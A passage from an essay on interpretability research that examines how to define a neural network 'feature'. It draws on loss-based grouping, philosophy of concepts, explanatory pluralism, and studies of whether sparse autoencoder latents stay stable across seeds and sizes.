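Both were consistently much larger than for random training photographs. This confirms that the photographs are outliers, but it is weak evidence that they were grouped correctly. A large change in loss over one step usually goes with a large gradient, as Rosenfeld and Risteski point out, so any selection from the extreme photographs would probably have produced high values, even one that mixed the sky photographs with the wheel photographs.

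### Grouping by algorithm

Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that an algorithm could sort the photographs. It could group those whose losses rise and fall together over time, or those whose gradients point in similar directions. Either method would replace recognizing them by eye with a rule that others could apply.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried grouping by loss history with language models instead of image classifiers. They trained a small model to add two three-digit numbers, a task where researchers know which skills each digit of the answer requires. Grouping the digits by their loss curves mostly sorted them by position in the answer, such as hundreds or thousands, but did not separate out the digits that required carrying a 1 from the previous column. Even in the group with the highest share of these digits, they made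 up only 51.4%.

They found carrying only after they split each change in loss into parts. Their method, POLCA, estimates how much of the change comes from the network's weights moving along each of several directions, then groups the examples separately for each direction. The highest share of carries in any group rose to 97.3%. Some of this improvement may come from having many more groups to choose from, but one of the first two directions already produced a group with 90% carries. So it seems that one example can depend on several features, and its total loss combines their effects. The same probably applies to a photograph of a plane with visible wheels against blue sky.

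Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied the method to a model trained on English Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one group of examples fitted a simple grammatical description. The algorithm formed the groups and a program proposed descriptions, but the researchers chose the final labels by hand after looking at each group's most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest its centre.

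Kangaslahti and colleagues discard directions along which the average loss doesn't fall over training, because these may reflect oscillation instead of learning. Rosenfeld and Risteski were studying oscillation, so this method isn't quite an automatic version of the 2023 procedure either. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues also drop the tokens whose loss rises along it, which on average removes about half of the Wikipedia sample. The remaining groups are clear, but they leave out so much of the data that they are closer to a collection of good examples than to a definition.

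Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that a sudden drop in loss points to a naturally discrete category, since the model has either learned the concept or hasn't. Even if so, that doesn't necessarily mean features have sharper boundaries than Rosenfeld and Risteski assume, because a skill that appears suddenly during training can still apply to inputs by degrees. For example, a classifier might learn to use sky within a few steps and still respond only weakly to haze.

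### Grouping by a rule stated in advance

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, took the opposite approach and defined their groups before training any network. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and trucks, and compared each photograph with the average of its class, pixel by pixel. They tracked 50 photographs in each of four groups:

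- Inliers are close to the average of their class and have the right label.
- Boundary points have an almost even mixture of cars and trucks among their 50 nearest neighbours.
- Input-outliers are inliers that the researchers moved away from the other class, by three times the difference between the two class averages.
- Output-outliers are inliers to which the researchers gave the wrong label.

Kwag and colleagues asked which photographs benefit when gradient descent takes steps close to the largest stable size. In their main experiment, these steps made the loss fall faster on both kinds of outlier and more slowly on inliers and boundary points. To test an explanation, they moved the input-outliers the same distance in random directions instead of a shared one, which largely removed the effect. Such a clean comparison would be hard to run on photographs sorted by eye.

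The drawback is that the groups don't correspond to anything like sky or wheels. The input-outliers are not real photographs, since some of their pixel values may fall outside the permitted range. Kwag and colleagues found a related pattern in unaltered photographs. At the edge of stability, photographs farther from their class average in pixel values tended to have gradients that more closely followed the direction of greatest curvature (rank correlation 0.39). The correlation is moderate, so pixel distance leaves much of the variation unexplained.

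Stated rules also involve arbitrary choices. When Kwag and colleagues switched to cats and dogs, moving the input-outliers by three times the difference no longer made them the most distant group, and the boundary points benefited instead. With a factor of ten, the input-outliers benefited again. The factor is as arbitrary as Rosenfeld and Risteski's choice of twenty photographs per group, but because it is part of a stated rule, others can change it and see how the results change.

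Kwag and colleagues also acknowledge that their groups suit simple networks best. In convolutional networks, which learn features from small patches of the image, a different group may dominate because the learned features change how inputs relate to gradients. Kwag and colleagues propose defining the groups by the network's representation instead, an approach consistent with Rosenfeld and Risteski's view of outliers.

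### Three working definitions and Lakatos's warning

Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of a feature and prefer one, but do not commit to it.

- **Any function of the input.** This is too broad because, like Ilyas and colleagues' definition, it admits mixtures such as "cat plus car". The properties that interest Elhage and colleagues also form reliably in different models, which arbitrary functions do not.
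- **Any property that people can understand.** This is too narrow. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on a chemical structure unknown to science, that structure should still count as a feature.
- **Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.** Curve detectors qualify, because they seem to appear in every sufficiently sophisticated vision model. A property that so far appears only in polysemantic neurons would qualify if a larger network gave it a neuron of its own.

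"Toy Models of Superposition" prefers to define a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. This definition excludes "cat plus car", assuming that no network reliably has a neuron for that, and it allows for features that people don't understand. The paper admits that the definition is "slightly circular". For example, suppose that a very large classifier has a neuron for planes against blue sky but none for sky itself. Either sky is not a feature or the network is not large enough yet, and to decide which, one would already have to know whether "plane against blue sky" is a single feature or a mixture of two. The definition is also hard to test, because failing to find a neuron in one network never rules out finding it in a larger one.

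Elhage and colleagues therefore warn against becoming attached to a definition too early. In a footnote, they cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* on the importance of rethinking definitions in research. The book is an imagined classroom discussion of a theorem about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the theorem, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a student suggests a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the result is 4. Some of the class redefine "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube. Others examine the proof for hidden assumptions and end up with better concepts as well as a better theorem.

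If the students had fixed a definition at the start and excluded everything else, they would have learned much less. This is a good reason not to treat any current definition of a feature as final, but it doesn't support having no definition. The hollow cube was a problem only because the class had stated a theorem clearly enough to have a counterexample. Similarly, "cat plus car" is a useful objection because somebody proposed that any function is a feature. Lakatos's example fits Elhage and colleagues, who state definitions and list their problems, better than it fits Rosenfeld and Risteski.

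### Family resemblance and prototypes

Ludwig Wittgenstein gives more direct support for explaining a word through examples. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he observes that board games, card games and ball games share various traits with one another, such as competition, skill or amusement, but he finds none that all games share. He compares games to a family, where some members have the same build and others the same eyes or way of walking. To explain what a game is, we describe some games and add that similar things are games too. Wittgenstein doesn't regard this as a substitute for a definition we have yet to find. A concept with blurred edges can still be useful, just as "stand roughly there" can be a good instruction.

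The word "feature" may well work like this. A curved edge, a wheel and a mention of tennis have little in common except that networks detect them. The idea applies less well to a single feature such as sky, because photographs of sky share an obvious property. "Sky" is hard to define mostly because this property comes in degrees.

In 1975, the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis offered an account that also covers degrees of membership. They asked people to list the attributes of items in everyday categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. Few attributes, if any, belonged to every item in a category. The items people rated as most typical were those that shared the most attributes with other members. On this account, a category has a clear centre of typical cases, or prototypes, and membership becomes less certain further out. Rosenfeld and Risteski's practice looks similar,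 as they let the most obvious cases represent a feature and leave its edges open.

Rosenfeld and Risteski, however, choose photographs with extreme changes in loss, and these may not be typical. The sky photographs with the largest changes might have unusually large areas of unusually saturated blue. A reader who learned the feature from them could form too narrow an idea of it, or mistake it for a colour when the network also responds to pale skies.

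Typicality also doesn't prove that a category lacks a definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although "odd number" has an exact definition that both numbers meet. Some photographs could therefore be better examples of sky than others even if there is an exact rule that nobody has found yet. Wittgenstein and Rosch and Mervis show that people can use a concept successfully without a definition, but they don't show that no definition exists.

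### "I know it when I see it"

Rosenfeld and Risteski admit that opposing signals are hard to quantify, but say that the signals consistently obey the maxim "I know it when I see it". The phrase comes from *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, a 1964 US Supreme Court case about a man whom Ohio had charged with obscenity for showing Louis Malle's film *Les Amants*. The Court found that the film was not obscene. Justice Potter Stewart agreed in a separate opinion, arguing that only "hard-core pornography" could be criminal. He described the Court's task in an earlier obscenity case as "trying to define what may be indefinable". He doubted that he could ever define hard-core pornography intelligibly, but said that he knew it when he saw it and that this film was not an example.

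Nobody else can check a judgement that rests only on "I know it when I see it". Someone who thought the film was hard-core pornography could not have shown Stewart his mistake, because he had stated no rule that he might have misapplied. A cinema owner could not have used the maxim to find out in advance which films were legal. A court can at least settle a disagreement by voting, but researchers have no such procedure. If one researcher sees "sky" in twenty photographs and another sees "backgrounds with little detail", the maxim gives them no way to choose between the two descriptions.

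Rosenfeld and Risteski partly answer this objection by publishing the unsorted photographs. Readers can see whether they would form the same groups, which is more than Stewart offered. But even if all readers agree, the network may be responding to something else. In the polynomial experiment, for example, one opposing signal was an interval of negative numbers, which nobody would have recognized as a feature.

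Rosenfeld and Risteski tested some features directly, for instance by giving the network a plain block of sky colour. This is harder for a texture such as grass. They could easily recognize grass, but that did not tell them which property of it affected the network's output. They say it is unclear how to make an image that captures exactly what the network responds to, so they used a real photograph with as much grass and as little else as possible.

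Researchers could make such judgements easier to check without defining the feature. Before seeing the losses, one person could sort a new set of photographs by sky and another could sort them by lack of detail. Each grouping would predict which photographs' losses move together at the next step and which move in opposite directions. The two people might still disagree about the bird in the haze, but anyone could check whose groups better predicted how the losses moved.

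## Letting the purpose decide what counts as a feature

Rosenfeld and Risteski didn't need a definition because their main claim relied only on clear cases. Other projects need an exact definition, and different projects may need different ones. According to the pluralist view, several definitions of a feature are legitimate and the choice between them depends on the task, much as Carnap gave "confirms" two definitions because scientists used the word for two purposes. Barez and colleagues lean towards this view. They leave open what mathematical form features take, and treat the methods for finding them as approximations that depend on each method's assumptions.

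### Three meanings of the word

Interpretability researchers often define features as a network's computational primitives, meaning the basic variables of the algorithm it carries out. They compare finding these variables to decompiling software, which recovers a readable program from machine code. This standard is hard to meet because a network may not follow any single clean algorithm, and if it does, researchers may not recognize it.

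For example, researchers gave three successive accounts of one layer in a small network trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. By checking every possible input, they first established that the layer multiplies pairs of numbers, but they could not say how. They later guessed that it approximates (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracts the second from the first, which leaves xy. Finally, they found that it approximates an integral of trigonometric functions. All three accounts predict the same products, so researchers could not choose between them from the network's answers alone.

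In practice, people usually use "feature" in a second, weaker sense, to mean a noticeable property of the input that the network represents, where changing the representation changes the network's behaviour in a sensible way. This is close to Freiesleben's two conditions, and a sky direction could meet it even if "sky" is not a variable in any algorithm. Much theoretical work uses the word in a third sense, where theorists assume a list of features and supply them as the input, as Elhage and colleagues did for their toy models.

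*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the possibility that most of a network's primitives correspond to nothing a person would recognize. Such a network would have many features in the first sense but few in the second.

### Two, four or twenty features

A toy example shows how one layer can have three different numbers of features. Suppose a network classifies twenty pictures, each of a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube, and one of its layers has two units. The first unit outputs 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second outputs 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. A blue egg has the activation vector (1, 1), and a red cube has (−1, −1).

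This layer most obviously has two features, colour and shape. One could equally count four, because each of the four types also has its own direction. One could also count twenty, by listing what the network does with each picture. All three descriptions are accurate for these pictures, but they lead to different expectations about anything else.

| Description | What it predicts | Where it would mislead |
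|---|---|---|
| Two properties | Subtracting 2 from the first unit turns a blue egg into a red egg and a blue cube into a red cube | It leaves out weaker clues, which may decide an unclear picture |
| Four types | The network treats all pictures of one type alike | It suggests that one can remove "blue egg" without affecting the other types |
| Twenty pictures | The network's answer to each of the twenty | It gives no prediction for a twenty-first picture |

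The weaker clues might be that blue eggs tend to be furry and blue cubes slightly translucent. A network would learn these too, because they reduce its loss a little. Someone who knew only about colour and shape might be surprised by the network's answer for a furry blue object of uncertain shape.

The four-type description fails in a different way. Removing the blue-egg direction from every activation vector turns the blue egg's vector, (1, 1), into (0, 0), as intended. But it also turns the red cube's vector into (0, 0), because that vector points in the opposite direction. In a layer with four units, one for each type, the removal would affect only blue eggs. But in that layer, the change that turns a blue egg into a red egg would not turn a blue cube into a red cube. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two layers by experiment, even though "two properties" and "four types" both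 describe the pictures correctly.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the two-unit layer would favour the four types over colour and shape. Its latents can't have negative strengths, so describing colour and shape would take separate latents for blue, red, egg and cube. Two of them would be active on each picture, with a total strength of 2. With one latent for each type, only one would be active, at a strength of 1.41, so the sparsity penalty would be lower. If the pictures also differed in fur and translucency, a large enough autoencoder might give every picture its own latent and rebuild all twenty vectors perfectly.

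A list of cases can be useful even though, as critics reasonably object, it isn't the network's algorithm and may give wrong predictions for new inputs. Software testers divide inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, and test a few from each group. Someone who has confirmed that the network treats all blue eggs alike can likewise test only a few of them. Single cases can also be the right level of detail. A language model that gives celebrities' birth dates has probably memorized them, and there is no general rule to find. Features therefore range from memorized cases, through groups of cases, to true primitives.

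One network may also require two descriptions. Suppose a language model represents a thousand animals as combinations of fifty attributes, such as furriness and size. The part that retrieves facts about elephants depends on the whole combination, while the part that predicts allergic reactions depends only on furriness. The model might also use the size attribute to represent houses. A list of only the animals or only the attributes would miss part of what the model does.

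### Mechanisms at several levels

Williams and colleagues defend pluralism with an argument from the philosophy of science. They object to the aim of "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase they quote from a 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. The metaphor goes back to Plato and suggests that a network has one natural division into parts, regardless of what a researcher wants to explain.

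Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and a part at one level often has its own mechanism at the level below. A neuroscientist may treat the firing of a neuron as a single step in explaining a behaviour, while a colleague explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models suited to different aims. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A larger autoencoder often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, and on this view that need not be a problem.

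The argument works better for descriptions at different levels than for rival descriptions of the same level. An account of ion channels is compatible with an account of neurons firing, because ion channels explain why a neuron fires. But two lists of directions for one layer may lead to opposite predictions about an experiment, as "two properties" and "four types" did, and then at least one of them is wrong about that experiment.

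Some researchers think one level has priority. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons and circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a computation together) are its legible building blocks, and that the field misread the early evidence of polysemantic neurons. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. This is a good reason to look at neurons first, but it doesn't make them the right unit for every question, because whether a neuron is easy to interpret depends partly on what one asks about it.

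Researchers usually describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what each neuron adds to a language model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated topics but has one simple effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Describing neurons by their output is useful for changing what the model writes. For someone who wants to detect discussions of hacking, the inputs matter more, because this neuron would also activate on text about the Gospel and cause false alarms.

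### Which tasks need a definition

Controlling a model, like finding and illustrating a phenomenon, may not need a definition. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a recent shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", which tests methods against measurable stand-ins for a practical goal instead of trying to explain the model. If adding a vector reliably makes a model refuse harmful requests, the vector is useful whether or not it counts as a feature. The user needs to know whether it will still work on new requests, and could not learn that from a definition of "feature".

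Counting is different. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, wanted to know when features appear and disappear while a language model is training. They trained separate autoencoders on the model at seven points in its training and adopted these rules:

- A latent is alive if it is active on at least 0.5% of a sample of 20,000 text positions.
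- Two latents from consecutive points are the same feature if the method pairs them and their activations have a correlation of at least 0.5.
- A feature is persistent if it stays stable in at least four of the six snapshots after the start.

The rules are reasonable, but the counts depend on them. A latent for mentions of tennis that was active at 90 positions would not count as alive, because the minimum is 100. Matching also allows a feature to change gradually. If a latent has a correlation of 0.5 with its successor, and the successor has a correlation of 0.5 with the next one, the correlation between the first and third could be as low as −0.5. This doesn't seem to have happened to the persistent features, whose early activations already correlated strongly with their final ones.

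With these rules, Stecher and colleagues found 51 persistent features in the smaller of their two models. Of these, 37 were present by step 1,000 of 143,000, which suggests the model learns most of them in the first 1% of training. But this result identifies a feature by the inputs that activate it, and the features' directions were still far from their final values at step 1,000. When the researchers put those early directions into the finished model's autoencoders, the model's loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features (0.90). The model therefore learned most of these features very early if they are identified by activation pattern, but much later if they are identified by direction. Both answers are correct, so researchers have to choose one of these criteria before they can say when the model learned a feature.

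Comparing two models requires the same kind of matching rule, and so does scoring methods for finding features. If one autoencoder finds 900 features and another finds 700, the difference means little unless researchers used the same rule to decide which latents counted.

Researchers may need a definition most when they claim to have missed nothing. Suppose a researcher removes every known sky direction from a classifier and announces that it no longer uses sky. A critic then finds a direction that responds to pale haze. This refutes the researcher's claim only if haze counts as sky.

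### Genes and species

Biologists have worked productively with several definitions of their basic terms. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 and deliberately left open what genes were made of. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group soon mapped genes along the chromosomes of fruit flies by recording how often offspring inherited two traits together. They did this about forty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. In the 1950s, Seymour Benzer found that the unit of function was larger than the units of mutation and recombination, and gave each its own name.

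The word "gene" still has two senses. A "gene for cystic fibrosis" can mean something that predicts the disease, and many different faults in the DNA can do that. A molecular biologist may instead mean the stretch of DNA itself, which in healthy people codes for a protein that carries chloride through cell membranes. The difference is a little like the one between a feature's content and its vehicle.

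"Species" also has several definitions. Zoologists often define a species as a group of populations that can interbreed with one another but not with others. This definition suits research on how new species arise, but it doesn't apply to bacteria, which reproduce without mating. Under another definition, a species is the smallest group with a common ancestry and a distinguishing trait. The choice of definition matters far more for counting endangered species than for describing how a bird builds its nest. Agapow and colleagues found in 2004 that researchers using the second kind of definition recognized 48% more species than researchers who applied other definitions to the same organisms.

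These precedents support the view that counting needs a definition but much other work doesn't. They are less reassuring about features, because biologists' definitions of a species mostly agree on clear cases, and robins and blackbirds are separate species under any of them. Nobody has shown that a direction found from labelled photographs, an autoencoder's latent and a group of photographs sorted by eye usually pick out the same "sky". Robins also existed before anyone classified them, whereas a latent comes from a second network that researchers trained, and may partly reflect how they trained it. However, researchers can run far cleaner experiments on a network than biologists can on a species, because they can copy the network, change one direction and run the same photograph again.

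Sometimes researchers can't postpone choosing a unit. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began with a Darwinian picture in which circuits compete to survive training. Its predictions differed greatly depending on what a circuit is, and CarolusRenniusVitellius concluded that this definition, which had seemed like a detail, was the real source of confusion.

### Rescuing a claim by changing its meaning

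If "feature" may mean different things, a researcher whose claim fails under one definition could switch to another. The debate about linear representations shows how this might happen. After Engels and colleagues found weekdays represented in a circle, Olah stopped requiring that features be one-dimensional and required only that they add and scale linearly.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) then reported results that seem to contradict even this. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four strengths, and two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one.

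A defender could reply, perhaps correctly, that these vectors are not features, because Hewitt trained them to have these effects and they may never occur when the model reads ordinary text. But without an independent rule that excludes them, this reply is like redefining "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube. The defender could propose, for instance, that a feature's vector must occur at similar strengths in ordinary text, and then check whether Hewitt's vectors do. If they do, the claim has failed. Otherwise, it survives in a narrower form that no longer supports predictions about vectors that researchers add themselves.

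Shone and Dunlap also changed the criterion, from what activates a neuron to what the neuron adds, and judged neurons more favourably. The change seems legitimate because they state it and test their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

Joshi and colleagues propose a safeguard that works under any definition. Researchers should state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions that would measure it, and the explanations their evidence can't tell apart. They illustrate the last point with two iron filings, one of them magnetized. Nobody can tell them apart by sight or weight, but a magnet reveals the difference. A researcher who writes down these three things before an experiment can't quietly change the meaning of "feature" afterwards.

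That still leaves researchers free to choose a convenient definition at the start. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* therefore treats the choice of unit as a hypothesis. The choice depends on what one wants to explain, and evidence from neighbouring levels can count against it. Neuroscientists have had to change their units. They first explained object recognition by single cells that respond to things like faces, and later by information that many cells carry jointly. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers left out every neuron that individually responded to the details of a task, and could still read off those details from the combined activity of the remaining neurons.

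The same test applies to the sky feature. A researcher who finds a single unit that responds to sky should check whether the rest of the layer still carries the information without that unit, and one who finds a direction spread over hundreds of units should check whether a few of them carry it equally well.

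## Whether a network has one correct set of features

Pluralists expect that a network can be divided up in several good ways. Anyone who wants a single definition of a feature has to hope there is only one, because the definition must describe one set of things. If two equally good lists of directions exist for the same layer, the layer's features depend on which list is chosen, just as a point's coordinates depend on the choice of axes.

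Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem rules out a second efficient list of features if the activations are exactly sparse sums of features that combine in varied enough ways. Whether real activations meet these conditions is an empirical question, which researchers have studied mainly by training many sparse autoencoders on the same layer and comparing their latents.

### What small autoencoders miss

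Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit is a combination of others). To test completeness, they trained eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs), ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. They then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call SAE stitching.

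Suppose a small autoencoder has no latent for wheels. Adding a wheel latent from a larger autoencoder reduces its error in rebuilding activations for wheels. If the small autoencoder already had a wheel latent, the rebuilt vector would contain the wheel direction twice and the error would rise, so one has to remove the old latent when adding the new one. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so Leask and colleagues used a shortcut based on the cosine of the angle between two directions. They counted a latent in the larger GPT-2 autoencoder as novel if its cosine with every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7.

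Leask and colleagues found that 657 of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest autoencoder were novel compared with the smallest, which had 768. One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest autoencoder had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest autoencoder's squared error was 3.29 on text that activates this latent, compared with 2.70 on other text. The larger autoencoder's error was also higher on such text, but only by about half as much. The researchers converted the 768-latent autoencoder step by step into one with 12,288 latents by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of similar ones. Each kind of step improved the reconstruction on average.

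This is good evidence that small autoencoders are incomplete, but it is little evidence about whether a network has only one correct set of features. An autoencoder with 768 latents can't have a separate latent for each of 10,000 features, whether or not those features are the only correct ones.

### Whether large latents have parts

The better evidence against a canonical set is that larger autoencoders seem to combine some latents from smaller ones, as well as split others. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting, in which a latent appears to divide into subcategories in a larger autoencoder. Their latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Leask and colleagues found that some latents in larger autoencoders instead resembled several latents in a smaller one. The sparsity penalty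 encourages this combining, for the same reason that it favours one latent for blue eggs over separate latents for blue and egg.

To look for such combinations, they trained a meta-SAE, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on the directions of another autoencoder's latents. The meta-SAE rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from one of their GPT-2 autoencoders as a sum of a few entries from a list of 2,304, using about four entries per latent on average. For a latent that responds to Albert Einstein, the entries were for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports, words starting with R, and references to Ireland, among other things.

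A language model that saw only descriptions of the active entries picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong answers were random latents, so this shows only that the active entries are related to the latent. The meta-SAE also explained only 55.47% of the variance in the directions, and the unexplained part of the Einstein direction might be specific to Einstein. Even if Einstein has a feature of its own, its direction would probably overlap with the one for scientists, because later layers could then treat Einstein as a scientist without learning to do so separately. The experiment shows that many latents in a large autoencoder share components, but not that these components are more basic than the latents.

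Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete list of atomic features. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task, and are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Zhang and Wang (2026) reach a related position in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They want one latent per concept and one concept per latent, which requires a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. Separate latents for dog ears and cat ears are redundant if "ear" is one concept, but a single ear latent mixes two concepts if dog ears and cat ears count separately. On this view, there is a correct number of latents only once someone has chosen the level of detail.

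### Changing only the random seed

Autoencoders of different sizes might disagree because they describe the layer at different levels of detail. Paulo and Belrose (2026) avoided this possible cause in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by giving their autoencoders the same size and the same data in the same order, and changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

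The latents of an autoencoder have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them up with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted two latents as a shared feature only if both runs paired them and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

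Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained from different random seeds on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with about 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The researchers then trained more autoencoders on the Pythia layer, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

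Many of the unmatched latents are not obviously noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description scored 0.865 at telling active from inactive examples. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else. But a good description is weak evidence that a latent belongs to a unique set. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

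In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on a layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they measured the share of the other autoencoders that had a counterpart, defined as a latent whose decoder cosine with the first was at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

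The unstable latents mattered much less to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of text positions on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate. The reconstruction still worsened far less than when they removed stable latents. Unstable latents also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. This suggests that the stable latents reflect something the model learned, and are not just an artifact of the autoencoder.

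### Features that persist

Peng and colleagues expected the opposite. Under their recovery principle, the latents of a small autoencoder should mostly reappear in larger ones. They tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For each model, they trained autoencoders on about 90 million texts at nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents.

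They paired latents from two autoencoders one to one, making as many pairs as possible whose decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. A latent counted as persistent if it had a partner at every larger autoencoder size. At 4,096 latents, 72.6% were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model. Matching latents by how similarly they responded to the texts, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%, respectively.

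Chance can't explain these matches. A cosine of 0.7 allows two directions to be 46 degrees apart, but two random directions in the Gemini model's 3,072 dimensions almost never have a cosine above 0.1. The 70% figure is high partly because of the autoencoder size chosen. For the Gemini model, persistence was 59.2% at 512 latents and 48.5% at 32,768, even though the 32,768-latent autoencoder had only two larger ones to match.

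In the second test, which varied the data, Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of latents matched across any two collections. They compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), which lists perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. PCA directions matched in at most 15% of cases, and usually in about 1%, so similar data alone doesn't explain the agreement between autoencoders. Shared texts may still have raised the higher figures, because only two of the ten pairs of collections were designed to have no texts in common. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post about language models, found that the choice of dataset changed the set of latents more than the choice of seed did.

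In the third test, on feature splitting, Peng and colleagues looked for latents that identify words by their first letter or first two letters, cities by continent or country, and species by their place in the tree of life. On average, latents matched both broad and narrow categories best at one of the two largest sizes. In some cases, a broad latent that had split at medium sizes came back. The table shows how many words with each beginning activated the best Gemini latent for words that start with "a".

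| Latents in the autoencoder | Active at once | "ab" words | "ah" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate latents had taken over most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", their term for latents that mix several true features. Suppose the true features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". An autoencoder with only one latent for them will learn mostly "pet", with a little of the other two. With two latents, it will do better to learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active for all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately, so one latent is again active for all pets.

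This account is plausible, but size alone may not bring the parent back. The second column of the table shows that the largest autoencoder also allowed four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents in the smaller autoencoders too, the "a" latent no longer disappeared and returned. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. That would strengthen the case for a unique list, since researchers could avoid splitting by choosing a better setting, but it means that the return of vanished parents is not independent evidence for the recovery principle.

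The "a" latent also shows a weakness in matching by direction. At 2,048 latents, it missed most "ab" words, but its direction still mostly matched that of the final "a" latent, so the two would probably have counted as the same feature.

### Whether the two bodies of evidence conflict

The studies conflict less than their titles and headline figures suggest, because they measure different shares of the latents. Peng and colleagues' persistent set at size 4,096 contains 2,974 Gemini latents, which is 72.6% of the small autoencoder but could make up at most 2.3% of the largest one. Most latents in a small autoencoder can therefore persist even if most of those in a large one change from one seed to the next. Peng and colleagues' seed test, in the last three rows below, shows the same decline with size that Paulo and Belrose found.

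| Study and model | Latents in each autoencoder | Matched across two seeds | Directions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% | Encoder and decoder |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% | Encoder and decoder |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini | 32,768 | 54.5% | Decoder |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini | 4,096 | 87.0% | Decoder |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini | 512 | 91.8% | Decoder |

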